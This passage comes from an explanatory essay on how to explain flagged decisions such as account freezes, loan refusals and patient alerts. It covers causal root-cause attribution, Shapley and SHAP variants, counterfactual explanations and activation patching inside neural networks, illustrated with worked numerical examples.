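Staff at the Bank of England have tried the method on the returns that banks and insurers submit to their supervisors. Mirchandani and Blaxland describe the work in *Using causal inference for explainability enhancement in the financial sector*, a November 2024 post on the Bank's staff blog. They based their graph on the formulae that supervisors use to calculate measures of capital, liquidity and profitability, drawing an arrow to each measure from the figures used to calculate it. They then fitted a mechanism for each variable with DoWhy, an open-source library that includes the method of Budhathoki and colleagues.

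Mirchandani and Blaxland examined an anomaly in a liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's buffer of liquid assets by its net outflows over 30 days of stress. The method attributed the anomaly mainly to the buffer. They plotted the ratio and its attributed causes, found very similar trends, and took this as confirmation that they had the correct root cause. This is weak support because a ratio tends to move with its numerator. They also warn in the same post against treating correlation as causation.

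They also trained predictive models and ranked the inputs by SHAP values, a popular way to explain predictions using Shapley values. The inputs with the highest SHAP values were those most correlated with the target, whether or not they had any causal link to it. This is a fair warning about SHAP values because anybody can check the formulae to see which figures enter the ratio.

A wrong graph can produce misleading conclusions, according to the post. A single model for all firms may be inaccurate because their businesses differ so much, but the alternative is a separate model for each firm. Mirchandani and Blaxland add that analysts can try to refute a causal analysis but cannot prove it correct, and that no single measure of its performance is comparable to a predictive model's accuracy.

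Little of this is causal discovery. Suppose a bank's buffer falls from £60 million to £40 million while its net outflows stay at £50 million. The ratio of buffer to outflows drops from 120 to 80 per cent, and it would certainly have stayed at 120 per cent if the buffer had not changed. But that follows from the definition of the ratio and doesn't explain why the buffer fell. Perhaps depositors left and the bank sold bonds to pay them. The formula doesn't include the effect of depositors on the buffer, or the effect of how a bank raises money on its outflows. A supervisor who wants to know what another £20 million of bonds would have done needs to know the second effect, because a bank that borrows short-term to buy them may increase its outflows too.

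The attribution is still useful for the narrower job of tracing a flagged total to the figures behind it. A total calculated exactly from other figures has no noise of its own, so the analysis attributes the anomaly to those figures instead. In the Bank's data, total arrears excluding one class of loans had the strongest direct link to total arrears, but contributed very little in its own right because it was the sum of three other categories. The method can also reveal a faulty return, because chance cannot explain a reported total that differs from the sum of its parts. The supervisor can then ask the firm to resubmit.

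Budhathoki and colleagues used a similar equation for the rivers. The weather affects all the stations at once and would have biased any coefficients estimated from the data, so they set the flow below the confluence equal to the sum of the three upstream flows plus a remainder. Their method then attributed almost all of the 16 March 2019 peak to peaks upstream. Much of that result follows from conservation of water, and the method assigned no share to the weather that caused all the peaks.

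### Missing causes and missing arrows

Frauds and medical emergencies rarely follow a known formula, so an analyst has to draw the graph from domain knowledge or learn it from data. If the analyst leaves out the payment chain's arrow from transfers to withdrawals, the withdrawals have no cause in the graph and receive the whole 5.55.

A hidden common cause leads to subtler errors. Budhathoki and colleagues show that when an event requires several independent conditions at once, each contributes the negative logarithm of its probability to the event's score. In the earlier traveller example, one customer in ten is abroad in a given week, and half of those spend heavily. Suppose four in five of them also log in. A foreign login together with high spending then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 and a score of 3.2. Travel contributes 2.3 of this, spending heavily while abroad 0.7, and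 logging in while abroad 0.2.

But the bank does not record travel. Its analyst sees a login with a probability of 0.08 and high spending with a probability of 0.05, and no arrow between them. Treating the two as independent gives a score of 5.5, with 2.5 for the login and 3.0 for the spending. This makes the event look ten times rarer than it is, because the effects of one trip are counted as two coincidences. According to Budhathoki and colleagues, unobserved common causes matter only for estimating the equations, and the method works if the analyst already has the right equations. The bank's analyst does not have them and could not estimate them from records that omit the trip.

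To measure how missing arrows affect the rankings of root causes, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial graphs, disturbed between one and five variables in each test case, and deleted 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the arrows before running the analysis. The rankings got worse as more arrows were deleted, but were never worse than a ranking by ordinary outlier scores. They caution against generalising from this result because all the equations were linear and the experiment did not cover reversed arrows or equations of the wrong form.

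One response is to learn the causal graph as part of the analysis. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* to explain why a predictive model made an unusually large error, which is often what a reviewer wants to know. In their main illustration, they disturbed one variable in an artificial system where a different variable was the best single predictor of the target. Over 50 trials, five methods that ignore causal structure almost never found the disturbed variable and mostly chose the best predictor, while the new method identified the disturbed variable. However, the new method learned the graph from 10,000 records, which came from a system of just the kind it assumes.

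*Causal-Copilot* (2025) takes automation further with an autonomous agent that infers a causal graph from a dataset, then uses that graph to attribute outliers by the method of Budhathoki and colleagues. Any mistake in the inferred graph carries directly into the list of root causes. A reviewer who receives such a list should also ask for the graph, preferably one the organisation committed to before the event.

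### Doing without the graph

A second response is to look only for a single dominant root cause instead of calculating a share for each variable. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* because the Shapley method needs an equation for every variable, which data alone cannot fully determine. The method also applies those equations at extreme values, where past records are scarce, and its computation time grows steeply with the number of variables.

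The published version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) assumes one root cause and a graph with at most one route between any two variables. Under those conditions, it justifies choosing the variable with the highest ordinary score, even if nobody knows the graph. The justification is about probabilities, so it allows for cases like the example in which Y had the higher score and X was the cause. Janzing and colleagues had proved that among cases in which one variable scores at least c, the chance that another scores at least c + δ is no more than e^−δ.

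The rule is therefore more reliable when the gap between the top two scores is larger. Y outscored X by 0.3, and under the bound a gap of that size can occur up to 75 per cent of the time. In the payment chain, the transfers outscore the withdrawals by 2.8, which lowers the bound to 6 per cent. A reviewer should give little weight to a ranking when the top two scores are nearly equal.

Fraud is a further difficulty because fraudsters choose their actions. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, stress that the bound covers anomalies drawn at random and guarantees nothing about a particular value. A fraudster can deliberately pick an ordinary value that has a large effect downstream. For instance, a thief might change the phone number on an account, as thousands of honest customers do every week, and then use the new number to authorise a large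 transfer. The transfer will have a very high score and the change of number a score near zero, even though an investigator most needs to find the change of number.

Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, present a method that doesn't need a known causal graph and allows cycles. This could suit banking, where withdrawals can weaken a bank and prompt more withdrawals. The method returns a shortlist containing the true root causes and any of their direct causes that share a feedback loop with them. It requires linear equations and a strong disturbance that spreads by the same equations as in normal times. They report encouraging results on simulated data and on real data from biology and cloud computing.

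### Altered mechanisms and faulty records

That last condition often fails in the cases that matter most, because a burst pipe or a new type of fraud can change how one variable responds to another. Janzing and colleagues allow for this by treating a high conditional score as evidence that the normal relationship did not hold. The transfers' score of 14.37 is strong evidence of that, but it does not show what went wrong. The noise may have been 5.0, or the transfers may have responded to the deposits 26 times as strongly as usual, since 26 × 0.2 is also 5.2.

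*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) lets the strength of each arrow in the causal graph vary, so the method can attribute an anomaly to a link between two variables as well as to a variable. One of the paper's examples is a delay between two servers caused by a faulty router. The method re-estimates the strengths from a batch of abnormal records. With a single flagged case, the analyst's prior assumptions mostly determine whether the anomaly is attributed to odd noise or an altered link.

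Sometimes an event is flagged only because the record is wrong, as when the hospital software misread a laboratory unit. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) criticises earlier methods for locating an anomaly without explaining how it arose, and models measurement errors and altered mechanisms together. Downstream variables can help distinguish the two. In the payment chain, the withdrawals rose along with the transfers, so the money really moved. If the withdrawals had been 0.0, the standard analysis would have found noise of 5.0 at the transfers and −5.2 at the withdrawals, two extreme events in opposite directions. A single wrong entry for the transfers would explain both. This reasoning works only if a downstream variable responds to the true quantity, not the recorded one. If a doctor reads only the faulty laboratory result, the doctor will respond to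 the error and the later records will agree with it.

A wrong record can also look normal. If a broken connection fills in the average value for every missing test, each entry gets the lowest possible score on a measure of distance from the average. Ebtekar and colleagues give the related example of sensors that all fail and report the same idle value. They propose treating an observation as anomalous if a computer program can describe it more briefly than its probability would suggest. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest such description exactly, and they present their work as purely conceptual.

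### Mild anomalies and short histories

Many flagged events are not rare. If a lender refuses the lowest-scoring fifth of its applicants and measures extremeness by the credit score itself, the typical refusal has an outlier score of only about 2.3, since one applicant in ten would do as badly or worse. Such a refusal has little abnormality to trace, and a few ordinary disadvantages may explain it completely. The travelling customer's login and spending were not very rare either, since one customer in 25 would show the same combination in a given week. Yokoyama and colleagues found in sensitivity tests that their method may miss the root cause when the disturbance is smaller than the average of the ordinary noise, or when the disturbed variable has no causal effect on the target.

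Short histories also limit how high a score can go. Okati and colleagues note that a score estimated by counting past records cannot exceed the logarithm of their number. Ten years of monthly returns make 120 records, so no month can score above 4.8. A bank would need about 1.7 million records to get the transfers' score of 14.37 by counting. With fewer records, analysts have to assume a shape for the distribution, and that assumption largely determines the scores of extreme values. A reviewer should therefore find out whether a reported probability of one in a million came from counting records or from a bell curve fitted to a few hundred cases.

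### Evidence from real alerts

Newer methods continue to relax the mathematical assumptions. In *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) present a method that handles curved relationships and noise whose size depends on the parent variables. They report that it is more accurate and faster than earlier methods on artificial graphs and on data from cloud services and supply chains. The method still assumes a known graph without hidden common causes, which is the assumption that failed for the traveller.

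Ebtekar and colleagues list fraud detection and intensive-care monitoring among the uses of anomaly detection, but the real data in the tests described above came from rivers, cloud services, supply chains and biology. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) applies the counterfactual approach to individual patients. The Bank of England's ratio is the closest of these examples to a supervisory alert, but Mirchandani and Blaxland had no independently confirmed cause to check their answer against.

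A convincing test on fraud alerts would use closed cases in which investigators had already established the origin of the problem by other means, and would hide their findings from whoever ran the analysis. Cloud engineers can create cases with a known cause by deliberately slowing down one service, but a hospital cannot make a patient deteriorate to test its software. It depends instead on past cases in which the cause was discovered independently, such as a log that recorded the wrong laboratory unit.

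## Finding which inputs made the model raise the flag

Tracing a laboratory error to a wrong unit explains how a false value entered a patient's record, but it does not show that this value, rather than her age or pulse, moved the score. To show that, a reviewer has to experiment on the model. The hard part is deciding which runs to make and how to summarise the results. Attribution methods and counterfactual explanations choose and summarise runs differently.

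### Dividing a score among its inputs

An analyst hardly needs a special method to find what each input contributes to the bank's formula for the frozen account. If every input starts at zero, switching on the foreign login adds 0.40, the high spending 0.30 and the change of address 0.05, in any order. In most machine-learning models, though, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose a model added 0.70 for a foreign login and high spending together, and nothing for either alone. The analyst would then credit the whole 0.70 to whichever input they switched on second.

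Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all orders, as they did for the noise terms in root cause analysis. The formula is the same, except that the effect of adding input i to a set T is now v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), where v(T) is the model's output when the analyst knows only the inputs in T. In the example, the login and the spending each get 0.35.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list the properties that make the rule attractive. The shares add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline. An input that never changes v gets a share of zero, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. No other rule has all four properties. But the rule gives unique shares only for a given v, and different choices of v can give very different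 explanations of the same score.

### What to put in place of a missing input

A model cannot run with a blank where an input should be. The analyst could enter a zero, but zero is a strange value for a patient's age or blood pressure. SHAP instead averages over the records of other people. There are two ways of doing so:

```
conditioning:   v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T ]
intervention:   v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]
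```

Conditioning draws the missing values from customers who match this one on the inputs in T, while intervention draws them from all customers, as if an engineer had set the inputs in T by hand.

The two methods can disagree about which input mattered most. Suppose, as before, that one customer in ten is abroad in a given week, and that four in five of those log in and half spend heavily. Suppose also that 2 per cent of customers have recently changed address. The average score is then 0.148, and both methods divide up the 0.70 difference between that average and the traveller's score of 0.85. Intervention gives the login 0.37 and the spending 0.29, while conditioning gives the login 0.29 and the spending 0.36. The ranking flips because a login is a weaker sign of heavy spending than heavy spending is of a login. Four in five heavy spenders also have a foreign login, so learning of the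 spending already lets us expect most of the login's 0.40.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) describe a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. When both are 1, conditioning gives each input a share of 0.25, whereas intervention gives the first 0.50 and the second 0. A positive share under conditioning therefore does not show that the model uses an input.

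Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is the right choice. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Travel, login location and spending are related in the world, but an engineer can enter a foreign login for a customer who never left home. The only causal knowledge required is that the algorithm's inputs cause its outputs, which is certain. SHAP's original theory called for conditioning, and its software used the interventional average as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the theory was mistaken and the software's average was correct, so researchers who tried to approximate the conditional version more closely were making SHAP worse.

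Intervening on inputs can produce records of people who could not exist. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) found in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that, in census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband". A model has seen no such records in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary. An engineer could even manipulate that output deliberately without changing any real prediction. For a reviewer asking what the model did, I still think this is a smaller problem than blaming an input the model didn't use. Blaming an unused input is plainly an error, whereas anyone can check how many of the runs used combinations that occur in the records.

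### Crediting causes further upstream

Intervening on the inputs gives the trip no credit, even though the trip explains everything. Suppose the bank starts to record travel (V) and the formula goes on ignoring it. Heskes and colleagues let each intervention take effect in the world before the model sees the result:

```
v(T) = E[ f(X) | do(X_T = x_T) ]
```

Setting travel to 1 now raises the chance of a foreign login from 8 to 80 per cent, and of high spending from 5 to 50 per cent. Setting the login to 1 changes neither travel nor spending, because no arrow runs from the login to them. Travel therefore gets a share even though its coefficient is zero. This share is entirely an indirect effect. The method reports it separately from the direct effect, which is the effect a feature has while the others keep their usual distribution.

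Frye and colleagues had earlier used causal order in a different way. They dropped the requirement that interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and averaged only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. When travel comes first, it gets credit for all the logins and spending it makes likely, and those two inputs get the remaining credit.

| Method | Travel | Foreign login | High spending | Change of address |
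|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the inputs | 0 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Conditioning | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Every row describes the same customer and formula, and adds up to 0.70 apart from rounding. A bank could truthfully publish any of them. Under conditioning, adding a column that the model ignores cuts the login's share from 0.29 to 0.22.

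Heskes and colleagues defend the causal version with a model of bicycle hire in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which is low for October and high for December. Intervening on the inputs gives nearly the same temperature-based explanation for both days. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, while the causal values credit both season and temperature. A 2023 comparison, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, says the causal version arguably gives the true causal effects on the output.

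The choice can also change what an audit finds. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value. When they placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status, sex had the largest value because it predicts many of the other features.

Asymmetric values can be unstable, however. Heskes and colleagues take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the shares change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even though the data and the model are the same.

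Causal Shapley values don't need a full causal graph, but the analyst must specify which groups of features come first in the causal order and why the features within a group are correlated. The real bank has no record of travel, so its analyst sees only that logins and spending are correlated. If the analyst attributes the correlation to a common cause, the login gets more credit than the spending (0.37 versus 0.29). If the analyst wrongly assumes that logins and spending influence each other, the spending gets more credit (0.36 versus 0.29). The method cannot credit a trip under either assumption, because the trip is missing from the data. The causal versions also mix an explanation of the event into the explanation of the model, so a reviewer who wants to know only what the model did should ask for the values under intervention.

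### A share of the score is not a share of the flag

The bank froze the account because the score reached 0.60, but the values 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05 were calculated without that threshold. To explain the flag, the analyst can apply the same formula to an output that is 1 if the bank freezes the account and 0 if it does not. Starting again from zero, the login alone gives a score of 0.50 and the spending alone gives 0.40, so neither is enough to freeze the account. Together they give 0.80, which is enough. Adding the change of address never affects whether the account is frozen, whatever order the inputs are added in. The shares of the flag are therefore 0.5 for the login, 0.5 for the spending and 0 for the address.

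Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, made this point with an example in which the gap is wider. Their model has three yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1, and a threshold of 1:

```
Y = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3
```

The Shapley values for the score of 22 are 6, 6 and 10, so A3 contributes most to the score. It contributes nothing to the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those already reaches the threshold. The Shapley values for the decision are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An input that contributes little to the score can also matter as much to the decision as the others. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.82, it would freeze the traveller's account only because all three signs were present. The change of address, which contributes least to the score, would then have a Shapley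 value of one third for the flag.

Even the shares of the decision don't tell the customer which inputs she would have to remove to save her account. At a threshold of 0.60, removing either the login or the spending is enough. At 0.40 she would have to remove both, but the shares are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose to report the sets of inputs themselves. They define a set as explaining a decision if changing all of its inputs to chosen reference values changes the decision, and changing only some of them does not. At 0.60 there are two such sets, {login} and {spending}. At 0.40 there is one, {login, spending}.

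Some facts about a decision do not appear in its inputs and outputs. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank turns her down without looking at it. SHAP tends to divide the blame about equally between her gender and her credit. The simple but-for test counts neither as a cause, because changing either one alone would not have got her the loan.

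A bank that checked credit first, and gender only for those who passed, would accept and refuse exactly the same people. Shapley values depend only on what a model returns for each input, so Alice's explanation must be the same at both banks. The banks differ in a step between input and output. Urbaniak and colleagues detect this difference by holding fixed that Alice never failed a credit check and asking what would have happened to a man in that position. A reviewer would need the bank's log to see whether it ever fetched her credit file.

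### Searching for the nearest different answer

Inputs such as income or blood pressure can take many values, so an explanation also has to say how far they would have had to move. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as a search for the closest case with the desired output. Given a person's data x and a target output y′, they look for the altered data x′ that solve

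```
min over x′, max over λ:   λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )²  +  d(x, x′)
```

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real person. In practice, the software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The distance they suggest is

```
d(x, x′) = Σ_k  |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k
```

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, the distance from the median within which half the records lie. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in age. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, and people find those easier to understand.

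The choice of distance has a large effect on which case counts as nearest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a prediction well below the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest case with an average prediction was a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. With the distance above, the nearest case was a white student with the same grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 33.5.

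The change of race shows that the model treated this student differently because of race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of the ways the answer could have changed.

### Ties and who breaks them

Often, many changes tie for nearest. Suppose a lender gives two points for every £1,000 of income and four for every year in the current job, with a pass mark of 110. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for ten years scores 100. She would have passed with £5,000 more income or another two and a half years in the job. If the median absolute deviations are £6,000 and three years, both changes have a distance of 0.83. So does any mixture of the two that adds ten points, such as £2,500 and fifteen months.

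The lender can break this tie without changing its model. If it calculates the deviations from a population with more varied incomes, so that the deviation for income becomes £10,000, the extra £5,000 has a distance of only 0.5 and income becomes the official reason. Yes-or-no inputs produce far more ties. If a model flags anyone with at least 16 of 30 warning signs, a customer with all 30 has about 155 million different explanations, each consisting of 15 signs.

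Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals and choosing the distance measure to suit the circumstances. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add a penalty for changing each input, to steer the search toward useful explanations. For example, telling a man that he would not have received a heart-attack warning if he were a woman is correct, but he cannot act on it, and an infinite penalty on changing sex rules out that explanation. They would have developers and domain experts choose the reference values. This is sensible for a company that wants to help its customers, but in a dispute it lets the company whose decision is under review choose the explanation. A penalty that keeps sex out of a patient's explanation would also keep it out of an auditor's. A reviewer should therefore set the distance measure and penalties independently, or at least obtain the ones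 the company used.

### Why advice needs a causal model

The applicant may read "with £35,000 you would have passed" as advice. Suppose she changes jobs to earn it. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score drops to 70, and the lender refuses her again. She would need £55,000 in a new job to pass. The statement was true of the formula, but it assumed her income could change while her years in the job stayed at ten.

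Heskes and colleagues raise this objection to counterfactual methods in general, because they treat the features as independent when a change in one may cause a change in another. This error can make the suggested change too small or too large. If the score also rewarded savings, a pay rise from her present employer might increase those too, and she could pass with less than £35,000. Sound advice therefore requires choosing an action she can take, such as moving jobs or asking for a rise, and using a causal graph to trace its effects on all the inputs. For a particular applicant, this takes the same three steps of abduction, action and prediction that produced the traveller's 0.15, and it also depends on equations that nobody can fully check.

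Wachter and colleagues concede that their method uses no causal model. They argue that an accurate one is very difficult to build and explain to a lay audience, and that one use of these explanations is to help people find mistakes in their records, which are independent of their other data. When the hospital's software misread the unit of a laboratory result, the patient's other values stayed as they were, so changing that one input and holding the rest fixed was the right experiment. The method also suits the statements the Court of Justice had in mind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as long as the company presents them as facts about its model and the customer does not take them as a promise about next year.

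### What one explanation rules out

Telling an applicant that £35,000 would have been enough doesn't rule out a model that would approve her at £35,000 and refuse her at £36,000. She will naturally assume that £36,000 would have been enough too, which is correct for the lender's formula but not for every model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this problem for local post-hoc explanations, which explain single outputs and are computed after the model is built.

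Their framework starts with what the recipient already knows, expressed as a class of functions to which the model might belong. The model's output for one person narrows the class to the functions that give that output. The explanation narrows it again, to the functions for which the same explanation would also be valid. They call the explanation informative if the second narrowing lowers the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels:

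```
R_n(G) = E[ max over g in G of  (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) ]
```

The x_i are n randomly drawn cases, and each σ_i is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) If a class can match any pattern of coin tosses, we learn nothing about those cases from knowing that the model belongs to it.

A model's gradient lists how fast its output changes with each input. For a linear model, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function, so no explanation could be more informative. But if the line has tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point reflects only the local wiggle and stops being informative, even though the model is still almost a straight line.

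Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the standard methods. Gradients are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, and so are ordinary counterfactuals. Interventional SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. For counterfactuals, the proof is that a sufficiently flexible class of models that can fit any n random cases can also fit one more, so learning the answer at one more point does not reduce the class's capacity. The SHAP result is less obvious because SHAP averages over much of the data, but the SHAP values at one point depend only on the model's overall average and on cases that match the person in at least one input. A deep enough tree can satisfy those constraints and still return any output for everyone else.

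SHAP values and counterfactuals become informative when the class of models is restricted to trees of limited depth, and gradients become informative when it is restricted to functions whose slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast. For instance, a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting the counterfactual can use up one of them.

The theorems assume perfect computation and an honest developer, so better software would not help. Günther and colleagues conclude that the recipient can deduce nothing tangible from an explanation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. They find it hard to imagine that present methods are appropriate for audits or for Article 86 of the AI Act.

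### Simple models and explanations with a guarantee

Günther and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an explanation method by looking at each case in isolation, because every practical method also tests the model on other inputs, and its explanations depend on how the model behaves on those inputs. They are responding to an objection the traveller could raise, that she asked about one freeze and has no interest in reconstructing the bank's model.

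That answer is stronger against a list of importance weights than against a counterfactual. "Without the foreign login your score would have been 0.45" fully answers a but-for question about the model, and a reviewer can confirm it by running the model once. It remains true however the model behaves for other customers. As the theorem implies, she cannot generalise from it, but a court deciding her case may not need to.

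The measure is also very strict. An "anchor" is an explanation that gives a rule, such as "accounts with these features get frozen", and the proportion of matching cases for which it holds. For trees of unlimited depth, a rule that holds for 99 per cent of matching cases counts as uninformative, because a tree could still fit any finite sample inside the remaining one per cent. Yet someone who applied the rule to randomly chosen matching accounts would be right 99 per cent of the time. "Uninformative" here means that the explanation does not reduce a worst-case measure of flexibility, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

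The result also depends on prior knowledge. For an auditor who has the bank's formula, the class contains only one model, so an explanation cannot narrow it further and is only a convenient summary. The theorem matters most for the customer, who receives a single explanation of a model that she cannot run and that the company has told her nothing about.

One alternative is to use models that need no separate explanation. Günther and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The bank's formula, for example, has four numbers, and a customer who knows them and the threshold can work out every counterfactual herself. Advocates of post-hoc methods reply that a simpler model may be less accurate. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise a difficulty that matters more in a review: replacing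 a model does not explain the decisions the old one made, and a system that combines several models may be impossible to replace with a simple one. They add that understanding a model as a whole does not automatically explain an individual decision.

Attaching a guarantee to an explanation can also make it informative. Günther and colleagues show that an anchor with no exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the model's behaviour across a whole region. For example, the bank's formula proves that the rule "The bank freezes every account with a foreign login and high spending" has no exceptions, and the rule covers 4 per cent of customers in a given week. A counterfactual becomes informative if the company guarantees that it is the nearest one, because then no smaller change would have altered the decision. For gradients, it is enough to state how far around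 the person the explanation holds and how much it can vary there.

Existing counterfactual software does not offer that guarantee, because it runs a local search and returns a nearby case with a different answer, which may not be the nearest. For a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, an exhaustive check would take about a billion runs, which is feasible if the model is fast, but checking several hundred inputs this way is impractical. A lender could instead build the guarantee into the model, for example by ensuring that a higher income never lowers the score if nothing else changes. The statement about £35,000 would then cover £36,000 and every income above it, but the applicant still wouldn't know what happens to her ten years of service if she changes jobs to earn the money.

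## Finding causes inside the model and testing its stated reasons

The methods described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish between the two banks that refused Alice a loan by different steps. A neural network keeps no log of its steps, but it is a long calculation, and anyone with a copy of its weights can read any intermediate number, overwrite it and let the calculation continue. Language models, which read and produce text, can also write out reasons for their decisions. A reviewer can treat these reasons as hypotheses about causes and test them by experiment.

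### Copying an internal state between runs

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, with a weight for each, and passes on a result called its activation. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tiny network that has one neuron, A:

```
A = max(0, L + M − 1)
S = 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.10M + 0.05K + 0.50A
```

A is 1 if a foreign login and high spending occur together, and 0 otherwise. The traveller still scores 0.85, and the bank still freezes accounts at 0.60.

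Activation patching measures what A contributed to her flag:

1. Run the network on her record and on a comparison record, here the same record without the foreign login. Save the value of A from each run.
2. Run her record again, but overwrite A with the value from the comparison run.
3. Measure how far the output moves.

| Run | Login | A | Score | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | Frozen |
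| Comparison record | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Open |
| Her record, with A from the comparison | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | Open |
| Comparison record, with A from hers | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Frozen |

Overwriting A lowers her score by 0.50 and keeps her account open, so the freeze depended on A. Copying A from her case into the comparison case freezes the comparison account, even though it has no foreign login.

Large models have millions of unlabelled neurons, so researchers first have to find the ones worth testing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for three small language models, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to identify France and then Paris. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and copied their activations from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question.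 One of the models then answered "France" instead of "Paris". In 26 of 32 such tests, the altered answer began with the intermediate name. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

The comparison with random neurons shows that the effect depends on which neurons are disturbed, but it does not show what information the chosen neurons carry. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to answer any such question, but there was no evidence that they held information about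 Paris.

The choice of replacement therefore matters as much here as it did for missing inputs in Shapley values. Even in the two-step questions, activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the calculation, regardless of what the copied activations contained. Anyone who claims that a group of neurons caused a flag should say what replaced their activations and whether activations from an unrelated case would have had the same effect.

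### Direct and indirect effects

Patching can also split an input's effect into the parts that take different routes. Let y(l, a) be the traveller's score when the login is l and the neuron's value is a, and let A(l) be the value the neuron takes without patching when the login is l.

```
total effect:       y(1, A(1)) − y(0, A(0)) = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60
indirect, via A:    y(1, A(1)) − y(1, A(0)) = 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50
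direct:             y(1, A(0)) − y(0, A(0)) = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10
```

This split comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to study people. In people, y(1, A(0)) cannot be observed because it combines two histories that cannot both happen. For example, it might be a patient's recovery with a drug but with the blood pressure she would have had without it. In a network, however, a patched run computes this value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that mediation analysis uses the same interventions as activation patching.

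When the routes interact, their separate effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the last term of the score were 0.50 × A × L. Overwriting A alone would still lower the score by 0.50, and removing the login while holding A at 1 would lower it by 0.60. These effects add up to 1.10, but removing the login without holding A fixed would lower the score by only 0.60. Auditors should therefore report what they held fixed for each figure.

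For many single flags, tracing an input's route through the network adds little. Correcting the misread laboratory value was enough to show that the error lowered the hospital patient's score. The route matters more when a model may be using a permitted input as a proxy for a forbidden one, as when it infers an applicant's race from the name of her college.

### Checking whether the network follows a procedure

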